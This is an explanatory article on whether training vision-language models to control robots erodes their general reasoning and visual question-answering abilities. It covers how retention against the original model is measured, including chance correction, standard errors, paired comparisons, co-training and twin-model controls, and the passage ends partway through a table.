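# Does embodied training degrade a foundation model's general reasoning and language abilities, and how is retention measured?

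## What does embodied training change in a foundation model?

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on a broad collection of text, images or both, and then adapt to many uses. A vision-language model (VLM) is a foundation model that takes images and text as input and produces text. It usually consists of an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which processes those numbers together with the prompt and writes a reply. A VLM can caption a photograph, read a chart or answer questions about either, but it cannot handle physical objects.

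Embodied training is the further training of a foundation model to act in a physical or simulated environment, from demonstrations or by trial and error. The model might learn to move a robot arm in a kitchen or press keys in a video game. A vision-language model (VLM) that can output actions after this training is called a vision-language-action model (VLA), a term that dates from *RT-2* (2023), by Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The original model is the saved copy from which embodied training started. Retention is how much of the original model's score on a general test remains after embodied training.

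Developers start from a VLM because robot data is scarce. Brohan and colleagues had demonstrations from 13 robots, gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen, while the strongest language and vision models learn from billions of tokens and images. They hoped the web knowledge would carry over, and some of it did: their model, RT-2, could work out that a rock would serve as an improvised hammer, or that an energy drink suits someone who is tired. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) likewise say they built their robot model on a VLM to inherit its general knowledge and problem-solving. If embodied training erases that knowledge, developers lose the main reason for starting from a foundation model. In November 2026, the review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) still called the evidence on whether web knowledge survives action training thin.

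### Three ways to make a VLM act

A language model writes by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. A robot's movement can be described by a few continuous numbers that specify how far a gripper should travel along three axes, how far it should turn about each, and how wide it should open. A language model that controls a robot therefore needs some way to connect token prediction to these numbers.

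The simplest solution is to have the model write the movement out as text. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLM on commands such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". *VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) rescales each number to an integer, for instance between 0 and 1000, and has the VLM answer an instruction like "put the banana on the plate" with a string of these integers. The architecture is unchanged, although VLA-0 retrains all the weights. Generating actions this way is slow. VLA-0 generates four actions a second on a desktop GPU, and the model in *Actions as Language* needed a median of 6.1 seconds for each round of action generation.

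Action tokens are discrete symbols that encode movements, so that the model can predict them as it predicts words. Brohan and colleagues divide the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins and give every bin a token. If the gripper can travel between −5 and +5 centimetres per step, moving two centimetres forward falls in bin 179 and standing still falls in bin 128. One of the two VLMs behind RT-2 already had a token for every integer up to 1000, so the team used those. In the other, they overwrote the 256 least used tokens. Goyal and colleagues object that fine control can require thousands of bins, and that taking over part of the vocabulary compromises the VLM's existing language ability.

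An action expert is a separate, usually smaller network that reads the VLM's internal state and outputs continuous actions. Physical Intelligence's robot model π0 joins PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, to a 300-million-parameter expert that starts out untrained. π0 produces 50 future actions at a time and can control a robot at up to 50 steps a second. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this design the current default in frontier systems.

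Developers train most such experts by flow matching. The network receives a mixture of a recorded movement and random noise, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction until it reaches a movement.

In one dimension, take a recorded movement of 1.0 and a noise value of −0.5. The halfway blend is 0.25, and the correct prediction is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. π0 takes ten steps of one tenth each, so every step adds 0.15 and the tenth lands on 1.0. (In their paper Black and colleagues print the difference the other way round, as noise minus movement, which would send their own update rule backwards; Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, prints it as movement minus noise.)

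### What the model trains on

Most embodied training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example outputs. The two examples below are invented. The upper one follows RT-2's format, which represents a movement as eight numbers.

| Kind of example | Image | Text input | Target output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | a robot's camera view of a counter with a can on it | What action should the robot take to pick up the can? | 0 179 128 89 128 128 128 255 |
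| Question answering | a photograph of people sheltering from rain | How many people are under the umbrella? | Three |

The leading 0 means that the task is not finished. The gripper then moves 2 cm forward, 0 cm sideways and 1.5 cm down, without turning and with its fingers fully open. The lower row is visual question answering (VQA), which is also the usual test of a VLM's general ability. Action-only training uses only examples like the upper row, and co-training mixes both kinds.

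In either case the training procedure computes a loss, which is large when the model gives the target output little probability. The loss on each number is about 5.5 if the model spreads its guess evenly over 256 bins and about 0.7 if it puts half its probability on the right bin. After each batch of examples, the procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This is the opposite of the gradient, a list of numbers measuring how strongly the loss responds to each weight. For an action expert, the loss is the squared error of the predicted direction, and the procedure updates the weights in the same way.

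In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries actions and receives rewards from the environment, rather than being given target outputs. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines the learner's goal as finding the behaviour with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The learner has no access to the rules of the environment, so it has to find this behaviour by trial and error. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for lifting a can at step 20, and each step of delay reduces the reward by 1 per cent, the attempt is worth about 0.82. A failed attempt is worth 0. Training then makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Kadam and Parsa describe SFT as the default for adapting a VLA to a particular robot, and say that RL from real deployments has only recently become practical at scale. Some developers use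 both in turn, as in *Qwen-VLA* (2026), where SFT is followed by RL on task success.

### Why other abilities can decay

Action-only SFT lowers the loss on action data, and RL on a robot task raises the reward for that task. Neither objective measures performance on charts, algebra or French. If a weight matters for both reading charts and steering a gripper, training will adjust it to improve the steering, regardless of the effect on chart reading.

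The standard argument looks at one small step. Write w for the weights, g for the gradient of the action loss, L for the loss on some old task and h for the gradient of L. A training step of size η moves the weights from w to w − ηg, and for a small enough step

L(w − ηg) ≈ L(w) − η (h · g)

where h · g is the inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two gradients and add up the results. A negative inner product means that the step which improves the actions also raises the old loss.

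An example with two weights, a and b, shows this effect. The action loss is (a − 3)², the old loss is (a + b − 2)², and the weights start at a = 1 and b = 1.1. The old loss is then 0.01, so the old task is nearly solved. The action gradient is (−4, 0), the old gradient is (0.2, 0.2), and their inner product is −0.8. Training on the action loss with a step size of 0.01 moves a to 1.04 and leaves b unchanged. The action loss falls from 4 to 3.84. The formula predicts that the old loss will rise by 0.008, to 0.018. It actually rises to 0.0196 because the formula ignores curvature.

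If action-only training runs to the end, a reaches 3 and b stays at 1.1, which leaves an old loss of 4.41. Both losses would be zero at a = 3, b = −1, so this small model has room for both tasks. Training misses that solution because the action gradient is always zero for b, so b never changes to offset the change in a. Co-training adds the old loss to the objective, and b starts to change.

The effect also depends on the starting point. At b = 0.9 the inner product is +0.8, and the same step cuts the old loss from 0.01 to 0.0036, so the argument doesn't imply that embodied training must do harm. At b = 1 the old loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no change from the first step. But that step moves a away from 1, and the gradients conflict from the second step on. A thoroughly trained original model is probably closer to this last case, in which the damage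 has to build up over a run.

Singh measured something like this in a 3-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma with a flow-matching expert, trained on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. With ordinary training and no question-answering data, the loss on held-out VQA examples rose from about 0.39 to 0.78 in 1,500 steps. In a separate run with a corrective method switched on, Singh compared gradients layer by layer and found a negative inner product in an average of 51.2% of layers per step. One of the two gradients compared was that of a penalty on drift from the original model's internal activity, which Singh used as a stand-in for the gradient of the old loss.

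The 51.2% conflict rate is weaker evidence than it looks, since two unrelated directions would also conflict about half the time. *MorphAct* (2026) reports that gradients from pairs of different robot tasks conflicted in the action module in 48% of observations, and the worst increase in another task's loss was 0.80%. The conflict at any one step is slight. Singh's explanation is that a small harmful component, under 1% of the gradient's energy, compounds over training, which fits the steadily rising loss. Although the loss doubled, accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge, fell only from 60.2% to 57.4%. The run was also very short by the standards of robot training.

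One possible reason action data pushes the model so hard in a harmful direction is that its gradient is concentrated in a few directions. In the layer that Singh examined, the 20 strongest directions held over 92% of the energy of the flow-matching gradient, against about 38% for question answering. Hancock and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the data, because robot commands look nothing like the web text and images the VLM was trained on. Before any robot training, their VLM gave far higher probability to movements described in ordinary words than to the same movements written in rarely used tokens. They argue that data closer to the original distribution requires smaller changes to the weights, small enough for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only a small added correction. When the model has an action expert, the expert's own untrained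 weights may also contribute, so some developers use insulation, which stops the expert's training signal from changing the VLM.

### Forgetting robot tasks and forgetting everything else

Catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new, was a concern long before foundation models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it as "catastrophic interference" in neural networks that learn one thing after another. The term "catastrophic forgetting" appears in the titles of Robert French's 1999 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* and a 2017 paper by James Kirkpatrick and colleagues. The 2017 paper proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

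A robot model's "earlier abilities" can mean the robot tasks it learned first or the language and reasoning abilities it had before robot training. Most work on continual learning in robotics tests whether a robot that learns a series of tasks can still do the first ones. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Huihan Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two VLAs, π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, on ten LIBERO tasks in sequence and measured how far success on each task dropped as the models learned later ones. While learning each new task, the models also trained on a stored sample of the earlier ones, about 20% of the data. Averaged over four sets of tasks, GR00T lost 2.7 percentage points on earlier tasks and π0 gained 1.6. Small robot policies without pretraining lost between 13 and 25 points with the same training procedure.

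The resistance to forgetting depends on rehearsal. When Liu and colleagues left out the stored data, π0 lost 70 points on one set of tasks and 56 on another, and GR00T lost about 75 on both. Kirkpatrick's penalty hardly helped, as π0 still lost 61 and 54 points. But once a task's data was restored, π0 regained its best score in 6 to 11% of the original training steps, while a small policy without pretraining often needed more steps than it had the first time. In terms of the two-weight example, rehearsal keeps the old task's loss in the sum, and here the old task is another robot task.

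None of this shows whether the model keeps the abilities it had before robot training. Rehearsing a task such as stacking bowls doesn't train the model on charts or crossword clues, so a VLA can look stable by the roboticists' measure and still have lost nearly all its other abilities. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) tested PaliGemma and two robot models derived from it on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. PaliGemma scored 53.8%, while the robot models, π0-FAST and π0.5, scored 9.9% and 8.2%. When prompted to describe a scene, the robot models produced incoherent text, though they succeeded on the LIBERO manipulation tasks between 70% and 96% of the time.

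## How is retention measured against the original model?

The simplest way to measure retention is to give the same general test to a model and to further-trained copies of it, as Aissi and colleagues did with PaliGemma and its robot-trained versions. The gap they found was so wide that the details of the method hardly matter. When the damage is milder, the choice of baseline, test and formula can determine whether a model appears to have kept three quarters of an ability or almost none of it.

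### The procedure

The baseline should be the original model rather than a similar one. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned Qwen3.5-9B, a VLM with 9 billion parameters, into a robot model named nanoAstra. They scored it on general tests before training changed any weights, and again during training. If the test conditions stay the same, the difference between two scores comes from the training and from chance.

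Some published comparisons omit the original model's score. Hancock and colleagues report that π0.5 scored 24.0% on MMMU, a test of college subjects, but give no score for PaliGemma, the model it was built from. Their results show that π0.5 is weak on the test, but not how much it lost. They instead compare π0.5, which has 3 billion parameters, with their own 12-billion-parameter model, and acknowledge that the difference in size confounds the comparison.

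A retention test should cover something the original model can do and the robot data doesn't teach. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni et al., 2023) is a common choice. It has about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. Nearly all come with an image, such as a chemical structure or a page of sheet music, and 94% are multiple-choice.

MMMU depends less on vision than one would expect. In *Cambrian-1*, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained VLMs with 23 different image encoders and tested them with and without images. On MMMU and three other tests, the average score differed by less than 5%, so these tests mostly measure the language model's knowledge. A robot model could lose much of its visual ability and still keep most of its MMMU score.

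Tong and colleagues built CV-Bench, which has 2,638 questions, to test vision more directly. The 2D part has 650 questions on whether one object is left or right of, or above or below, another, and 788 on counting, with wrong options close to the correct number. The 3D part has 600 questions on which of two objects is nearer to the camera and 600 on which of two is nearer to a third.

Both models then answer the same questions with the same prompt and the same decoding settings, which are the rules for picking words from the model's probabilities. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a model is right two thirds of the time when it samples its answers and three quarters of the time when it always gives the most likely one. A researcher who sampled from the VLA but took the most likely answers from the original would record a loss of about eight points even if the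 VLA had forgotten nothing. Whether the model reasons before it answers can matter just as much. Qwen3.5-9B completed 3.2% of Guo and colleagues' simulated robot tasks without a reasoning step and 8.2% with one.

Robot models are harder to test on identical inputs. π0.5 takes images from several cameras, but an ordinary VQA question has only one picture, so Hancock and colleagues used that picture as the main camera input and masked the others. This unfamiliar arrangement may explain part of π0.5's low score.

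The last step is to report control success alongside retention, because either score alone is easy to make perfect. A model whose weights never change retains everything but learns nothing, while a model that can no longer write a sentence may still stack bowls well. Plotting retention against control success shows how models compare on both. The Pareto frontier of that plot is the set of models that no other model matches on both measures and beats on at least one. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a game-playing agent, frames the tension between acting and general reasoning in these terms.

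Suppose, with invented numbers, that an original model succeeds at 3% of robot tasks. Model A keeps 90% of the original's general score and succeeds at 18% of the tasks, model B keeps 70% and succeeds at 15%, and model C keeps 40% and succeeds at 30%. B is off the frontier because A scores higher on both measures. The original, A and C are on it, and the choice among them depends on what the robot is for. The real model nanoAstra resembles A. It kept 91% of its original MMMU score and completed 17.8% of the robot tasks, against 3.2% for the original model without reasoning.

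### Points, percentages and chance

Write s0 for the original model's score on a test and s1 for the score after embodied training. Let c be the score that a model would get by guessing. Researchers can then state the loss as

change in points = s1 − s0

relative change = (s1 − s0) / s0

chance-corrected retention = (s1 − c) / (s0 − c)

Raw retention is s1/s0, the model's score after embodied training divided by the original model's score, which equals one plus the relative change. Chance-corrected retention is 100% if the score is unchanged and 0% if it has fallen to the level expected from guessing.

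Raw retention suggests much less knowledge loss than chance-corrected retention for OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA trained from a VLM called Prismatic. In Hancock and colleagues' results, Prismatic scores 35.0% on MMMU and OpenVLA scores 26.3%. The change is −8.7 points, or −25% in relative terms, so raw retention is 75%. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%. Prismatic would then be 10 points above chance and OpenVLA 1.3 points above it, so chance-corrected retention would be 13%.

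MMMU's actual guessing rate is a little lower, partly because about 6% of its questions aren't multiple choice. Yue and colleagues measured a random guesser and a strategy of always choosing the subject's most frequent option. Both scores differ between the validation split (900 questions) and the test split (10,500 questions), and Hancock and colleagues don't state which they used.

| Guessing strategy | c | OpenVLA's chance-corrected retention |
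|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely options | 25.0 | 13% |
| Random choice, validation split | 22.1 | 33% |
| Random choice, test split | 23.9 | 22% |
| Most frequent option, validation split | 26.8 | −6% |
| Most frequent option, test split | 25.8 | 5% |

None of these values is close to 75%. OpenVLA kept at most about a third of Prismatic's advantage over guessing, and answering without reading the questions scores about as well as OpenVLA on either split. Llama 2 7B, a text-only model, scored 30.1% on the validation split without the images in Yue and colleagues' tests.

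Chance correction magnifies noise. Prismatic's advantage over chance is so small that an error of one or two points in either score changes the result substantially. On 900 questions, the 33% in the table has a standard error of roughly 12 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the raw 75%. It's therefore worth publishing s0 and s1 themselves, so that readers can make the correction with whatever c they think right.

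### Replies in the wrong format

OpenVLA's 26.3% on MMMU is more likely to come from the scoring rule than from a surviving ability, since it scored zero on most of the other tests in the same comparison. Yue and colleagues' program searches each reply for an option letter or a concluding phrase. If it finds no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random, so a model that produced only action tokens would still score in the low twenties. Hancock and colleagues used lmms-eval, an open-source package with standard versions of many tests. If the package follows Yue and colleagues' rule, OpenVLA's 26.3% and its zeros may reflect the same failure, scored under different rules.

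A zero on a multiple-choice test is a sign that the format is at fault, because a model guessing at random among four options would get all of 100 questions wrong only about three times in ten trillion. The zero means that the scoring program couldn't use the replies, so it doesn't show what the model knows. Researchers have looked for that knowledge by probing the model's internal layers and by letting the robot answer through its movements.

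The simplest control is to report unusable replies separately from wrong ones. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), a paper on training a VLM for geographic questions, comes close to this by reporting a refusal rate beside each accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The refusal rate is 3.3% for the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.0% for the paper's model, Geo-R1. Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, apply the idea to robots that answer by placing a cube on one of two pictures. They count a cube that lands on neither picture separately from a wrong choice, and they treat a score as different from guessing only if it falls outside an interval around 50%.

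Another control is to score the model without a written reply. A researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next token and takes the highest as the answer. Miller recommends next-token probabilities because they reduce noise. They also help with format, because a VLA may put nearly all its probability on action tokens and still rank the right letter above the other three. The method doesn't work for questions that need a chain of reasoning before the answer.

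### How large a difference is noise

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, so that a score s on n right-or-wrong questions has a standard error of

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on the whole pool. The two scores lie within 1.96 standard errors of each other about 95% of the time.

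In an invented test of 30 questions, the original model gets 18 right (60%) and the VLA gets 13 right (43%), a relative fall of 28%. The standard errors are 8.9 and 9.0 points. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 12.7 points. The fall of 16.7 points is only 1.3 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 42 points to a gain of 8. With the same percentages on 300 questions, the fall would be 4.1 standard errors, which would be hard to dismiss as chance.

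A model can appear to lose general ability on a small test split but not on a larger one. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* compares Geo-R1-Zero, whose extra training had nothing to do with robots, with the original model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on MMMU. On the 150-question development split, Geo-R1-Zero scores 50.7% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 58.0%, a relative drop of about one eighth. The difference is 11 questions, or about 1.3 standard errors. On the 900-question validation split, the two models score 54.3% and 54.2%.

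Because both models answer the same questions, retention studies can use a paired comparison, which scores each question −1 if only the original was right, +1 if only the VLA was right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these scores divided by the square root of n. This error is smaller than the one from the formula above if the two models tend to miss the same questions, as a model and its fine-tuned version usually will.

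In the invented test, the original model got 18 answers right and the VLA got 13, but these totals don't show which answers changed. If the VLA lost 7 of the original's right answers and gained 2 new ones, the paired standard error is 9.7 points and the fall is 1.7 standard errors. If it lost 5 and gained none, the standard error is 6.9 points and the fall is 2.4 standard errors. A paper that reports only totals leaves out the changes on each question, which are better evidence. Even the second case calls for caution because so few answers changed. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, all five would go the same way one time in sixteen.

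Noise also comes from sampling, because a model that samples its words may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Averaging several answers per question reduces this part of the variance, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Averaging answers also doesn't account for variation between training runs. Training again with a different random seed would produce a different VLA, so a claim about a training method, rather than one particular model, needs several training runs.

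Miller also warns about questions that come in groups, such as ten questions on the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong, so the group carries less information than ten unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

Robot evaluations have the same structure. nanoAstra's 17.8% comes from 10 runs on each of 50 tasks. If all 500 runs were independent, its standard error would be 1.7 points. If the ten runs of a task always succeeded or failed together, only 50 results would be independent, and the standard error would be 5.4 points. The true standard error is probably somewhere in between. Even in the worst case, the 14.6-point gap to the original model would be about 2.4 standard errors.

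### Averages, and tests the original already fails

A steady average can hide a large loss in one skill. *SpatialThinker* (2025), a paper on spatial reasoning, gives CV-Bench results task by task for many models. Among them are Qwen 2.5-VL-3B and VLAA-Thinker-3B, a version of it that its developers trained further to reason before answering. (Despite the name, it isn't a robot model.)

| | Counting | Relative position | Depth | Distance | Average |
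|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-VL-3B | 61.5 | 58.3 | 67.3 | 53.0 | 60.1 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 61.6 | 83.5 | 53.0 | 46.8 | 61.3 |

Relative position improved by 25 points and depth fell by 14, but the average rose by 1.2, so the average alone would make the extra training look harmless. A depth question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, and the chance-corrected retention of depth is (53.0 − 50) / (67.3 − 50), or 17%. Publishing results for each skill would show such losses, preferably with the number of questions, since a skill with 600 questions has a larger standard error than the full test with 2,638.

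A retention test is informative only if the original model beats guessing by several standard errors, which is easy to check before robot training begins. In the distance column, Qwen 2.5-VL-3B scores 53.0%, which on 600 questions is only 1.5 standard errors above guessing. Chance-corrected retention comes out at −107%, which is meaningless because the formula divides by the original model's advantage over guessing, and that advantage may not exist. A researcher might also wrongly report that training did no damage if a VLA scored 50% on a test where the original scored 51%, even though the original had shown almost no ability that training could damage.

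### Twin models

Co-training makes the comparison with the original harder to interpret. If a developer mixes robot data with image questions that resemble the test, the image questions may raise the test score while the robot data lowers it. Suppose the original and the co-trained VLA both score 60%, so retention is 100%. Suppose also that a second model, trained from the same checkpoint with the same image questions but no robot data, scores 66%. The robot data then lowered the score by six points, a loss that does not appear in the comparison with the original.

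The twin must be trained on the same image questions, the same number of times and on the same schedule, so that the two models differ in only one way. Training a twin doubles part of the training cost, which may be why such twins are uncommon. A cheaper precaution is to include a few tests that don't resemble the mixed-in data. Researchers also need to check for overlap between training and test images. For example, CV-Bench takes some of its images from COCO, a photograph collection that many VQA training sets also use.

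A similar design works for other confounds. A VLA may differ from its baseline in image resolution or in which weights were trained, and either difference could change the score. To isolate the effect of writing actions in words, Hancock and colleagues trained a second model on the same data with the same procedure, but replaced the digits in every action with the ten least likely tokens of the vocabulary. The original model scored 46.0% on MMMU, the version with ordinary digits 42.7%, and the version with rare tokens 45.9%. The gap between the last two is 3.2 points, about 1.4 standard errors if the test was the 900-question split. So MMMU shows no sign that ordinary digits protected the model better, as the design intended. Comparing the method with OpenVLA alone could not have shown this, because the two VLAs also differ in size, original model and robot data.

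### Tracking retention during training

Most papers measure retention once, at the end of training. Guo and colleagues tracked it throughout nanoAstra's training, which updated all 9 billion weights in a single pass over the data. The data contained 5,310 hours of robot recordings and 1.55 million general image-and-text examples. The general examples supplied 37.3% of the tokens the model learned to predict.

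nanoAstra writes its actions as short text commands, such as one to move five centimetres along an axis, together with a description of the progress so far. During robot training it always receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that describes the robot and the permitted commands. Guo and colleagues intended this prompt to confine the changes to robot contexts and leave the model's other behaviour alone.

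Accuracy on the general tests fell and fluctuated early in training, then recovered and became steadier. The table compares the original model with the final checkpoint. ERQA is a Google DeepMind question set on embodied reasoning, the kind of judgements about space, objects and movement that a robot needs. The chance-corrected column uses assumed guessing rates of 22.1% for MMMU, 25% for ERQA, 34% for CV-Bench-2D (two options for position questions and about five for counting) and 50% for CV-Bench-3D.

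| Test | Original | nanoAstra | Change in points | Raw retention | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 58.6 | 53.1 | −5.5 | 91% | 85% |
| ERQA | 47.3 | 41.0 | −6.3 | 87% | 72% |
| CV-Bench-2D | 82.2 | 81.6 | −0.6 | 99% | 99% |
| CV-Bench-3D | 92.6 | 87.6 | −5.0 | 95% | 88% |

The loss on CV-Bench-2D is about 0.4 standard errors, well within noise. The loss on CV-Bench-3D is about four standard errors and almost certainly real. The loss on MMMU is 2.4 standard errors if Guo and colleagues used the 900-question split. The ERQA score fell the furthest, which is surprising because ERQA is the test closest to what a robot does. However, ERQA has only 400 questions, and the drop is about 1.8 standard errors.

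Because retention dips early in training, a researcher who stopped the run in the middle would report worse retention than one who let it finish, so papers that test at different stages are hard to compare. Researchers may also be tempted to save many checkpoints and publish the one with the best general scores. Some of that checkpoint's advantage will be luck and will tend to disappear on fresh questions. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of tests and reporting its scores on another avoids this problem.

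The reason the scores recovered is less clear. The general examples are an obvious candidate because they kept training the model on ordinary questions, and in Singh's short run without such data, the loss on held-out questions only rose. The general examples included 204,000 on counting and reasoning, which may explain why scores recovered almost completely on the 2D half of CV-Bench, where more than half the questions involve counting. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also shrank towards the end of the run, and smaller steps would make late scores steadier whatever the data. The system prompt may have helped too. Guo and colleagues report no run that left out the general examples or the prompt, and none that used only the general examples, so their curve doesn't show how much each factor contributed. They expect a broader mixture of general data to reduce the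 remaining drop in scores.

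## How much visual understanding survives, and does mixing in ordinary data help?

Guo and colleagues' nanoAstra kept 87% to 99% of its original scores on four general tests, but more than a third of the tokens it was trained to predict came from general examples. When developers leave such examples out, the model usually stops answering questions altogether.

### Action-only training

Hancock and colleagues tested Prismatic and two robot models built from it on twelve VQA benchmarks. OpenVLA was trained on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of recordings from many kinds of robot. ECoT (embodied chain-of-thought) was trained on a single robot dataset, BridgeData V2, and writes out its reasoning before each movement. MME is scored out of 2,800, and the other scores are percentages.

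| Test | Subject | Prismatic | OpenVLA | ECoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | college subjects | 35.0 | 26.3 | 26.6 |
| MMStar | questions that need the image | 38.8 | 0 | 0 |
| MME | yes-or-no questions | 1456.6 | 0 | 0 |
| OCRBench | reading text in images | 32.0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| MMBench, English | perception and reasoning | 66.2 | 0 | 3.7 |
| MMBench, Chinese | perception and reasoning | 55.7 | 43.0 | 4.1 |
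| TextVQA | text in photographs | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DocVQA | scanned documents | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| InfoVQA | infographics | 19.7 | 0 | 0 |
| AI2D | science diagrams | 54.6 | 0 | 0 |
| ChartQA | charts | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| RealWorldQA | everyday scenes | 30.8 | 0 | 25.6 |

OpenVLA scores zero on ten of the twelve tests. ECoT scores zero on seven and below 5% on three more. OpenVLA probably scores zero because it replies with a movement when the test expects an answer like "B" or "14%". It therefore can't be used to read charts, even if its weights retain the ability.

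ECoT's zeros need a different explanation, because it still writes English. It was trained to write sentences about the task and the next movement, and it probably answers a question about a chart with similar sentences. Training a model to write about robots evidently doesn't preserve its tendency to answer questions. ECoT was also trained on far less varied robot data than OpenVLA, so one dataset is enough to cause the collapse.

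The few nonzero scores are poor evidence that the models kept their visual understanding. Random guessing could produce both ECoT's and OpenVLA's MMMU scores. OpenVLA scored 43.0% on the Chinese version of MMBench but zero on the English version. Robot training with English instructions is unlikely to erase a model's English but spare its Chinese, so the gap more likely comes from an oddity in the scoring.

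Other teams have found the same collapse. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter VLM, on robot data alone. Its score on POPE, which tests for hallucination by asking whether a given object appears in a photograph, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. A model that answered "yes" to every question without using the image would score about 50%, so the near-zero score suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) report that their action-only model can no longer produce valid text, and they print a dash in place of each score. *VLA-GSE* (2026) also reports a clear decline across general tests after robot training that updated all of Qwen3-VL-4B's weights.

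The collapse takes thousands of training steps. PaliGemma lost only about three points on OK-VQA in Singh's 1,500-step run. *StarVLA* (2026), which describes an open-source toolkit for building VLAs, plots RefCOCO-g scores over a longer run. In that test, a model draws a box around a described object, and the box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. With action-only training, the score fell to nearly random within 20,000 steps.

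### How co-training works

Co-training keeps the model practising what it could already do, because the loss that training lowers becomes

L_total = L_action + λ L_general

where L_action is the loss on robot movements, L_general is the loss on predicting the next word of an ordinary answer, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. The developer also chooses a mixing ratio, the proportion of robot examples to general ones. Both settings control how strongly the general data pulls on the model's weights. Using general data on half as many steps has roughly the same average effect as halving λ.

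In the two-weight example, the action loss was (a − 3)², the old loss was (a + b − 2)², and action-only training ended with an old loss of 4.41. Suppose training also includes the old loss, with λ = 1 and the same step size of 0.01. The old loss still rises at first, to about 0.34 after 40 steps, because the action gradient starts much larger. It then falls, returning to its starting value of 0.01 by about step 290.

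With λ = 0.1, the old loss climbs to about 2.3 after 120 steps and takes about 1,670 steps to return to 0.01. Both runs eventually bring both losses to zero, so λ only affects how far the old loss rises and how long it takes to recover. A researcher who stopped at step 200 would see an old loss of about 2.0 with λ = 0.1 and 0.04 in the other run, and might conclude that co-training at the lower weight doesn't work.

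Retaining old abilities is easier in the example than in a real network for two reasons. First, its two weights can be set to solve both tasks perfectly, which may not be possible in a real model. Second, its general loss measures exactly the old task, whereas the data that real developers mix in covers only a sample of the original model's abilities. Mixing in questions about photographs will protect chart reading only if the two tasks depend on many of the same weights.

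Developers have mixed ordinary data into robot training since the term VLA was introduced. Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 on both robot demonstrations and web data, which they called co-fine-tuning. Because the web dataset was far larger, they sampled the robot data more heavily than its share of the total. Their main argument for co-fine-tuning was that it improved robot control, since the robot handled unfamiliar objects and scenes better when web data stayed in the mixture. Later developers, including Google DeepMind with its game-playing agent SIMA 2, also use co-training to retain general abilities.

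### Experiments that disagree

Yu and colleagues compared training on robot data alone with co-training on a 1:1 mixture of robot data and general VQA, using the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B models. They tracked scores during training on POPE, on SEED-Bench and MME, which cover general visual understanding, and on ScienceQA, which has school science questions. They describe a "precipitous decline" with both kinds of training. They also write that co-training "merely mitigates the symptoms", which suggests that the mixture slowed or softened the decline without stopping it. They propose keeping a frozen copy of the VLM beside the one that learns to act.

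Fan and colleagues found the opposite. Their model, NEO-VLA, combines a flow-matching action expert with a 2-billion-parameter VLM that processes image patches without a separate image encoder. They compared the VLM's scores before robot data changed it with its scores after co-training.

| Test | Before | After co-training | Raw retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, English | 82.7 | 81.2 | 98% |
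| RealWorldQA | 66.8 | 68.4 | 102% |
| AI2D | 82.9 | 82.3 | 99% |
| TextVQA | 76.6 | 76.4 | 100% |
| ChartQA | 80.8 | 80.4 | 100% |

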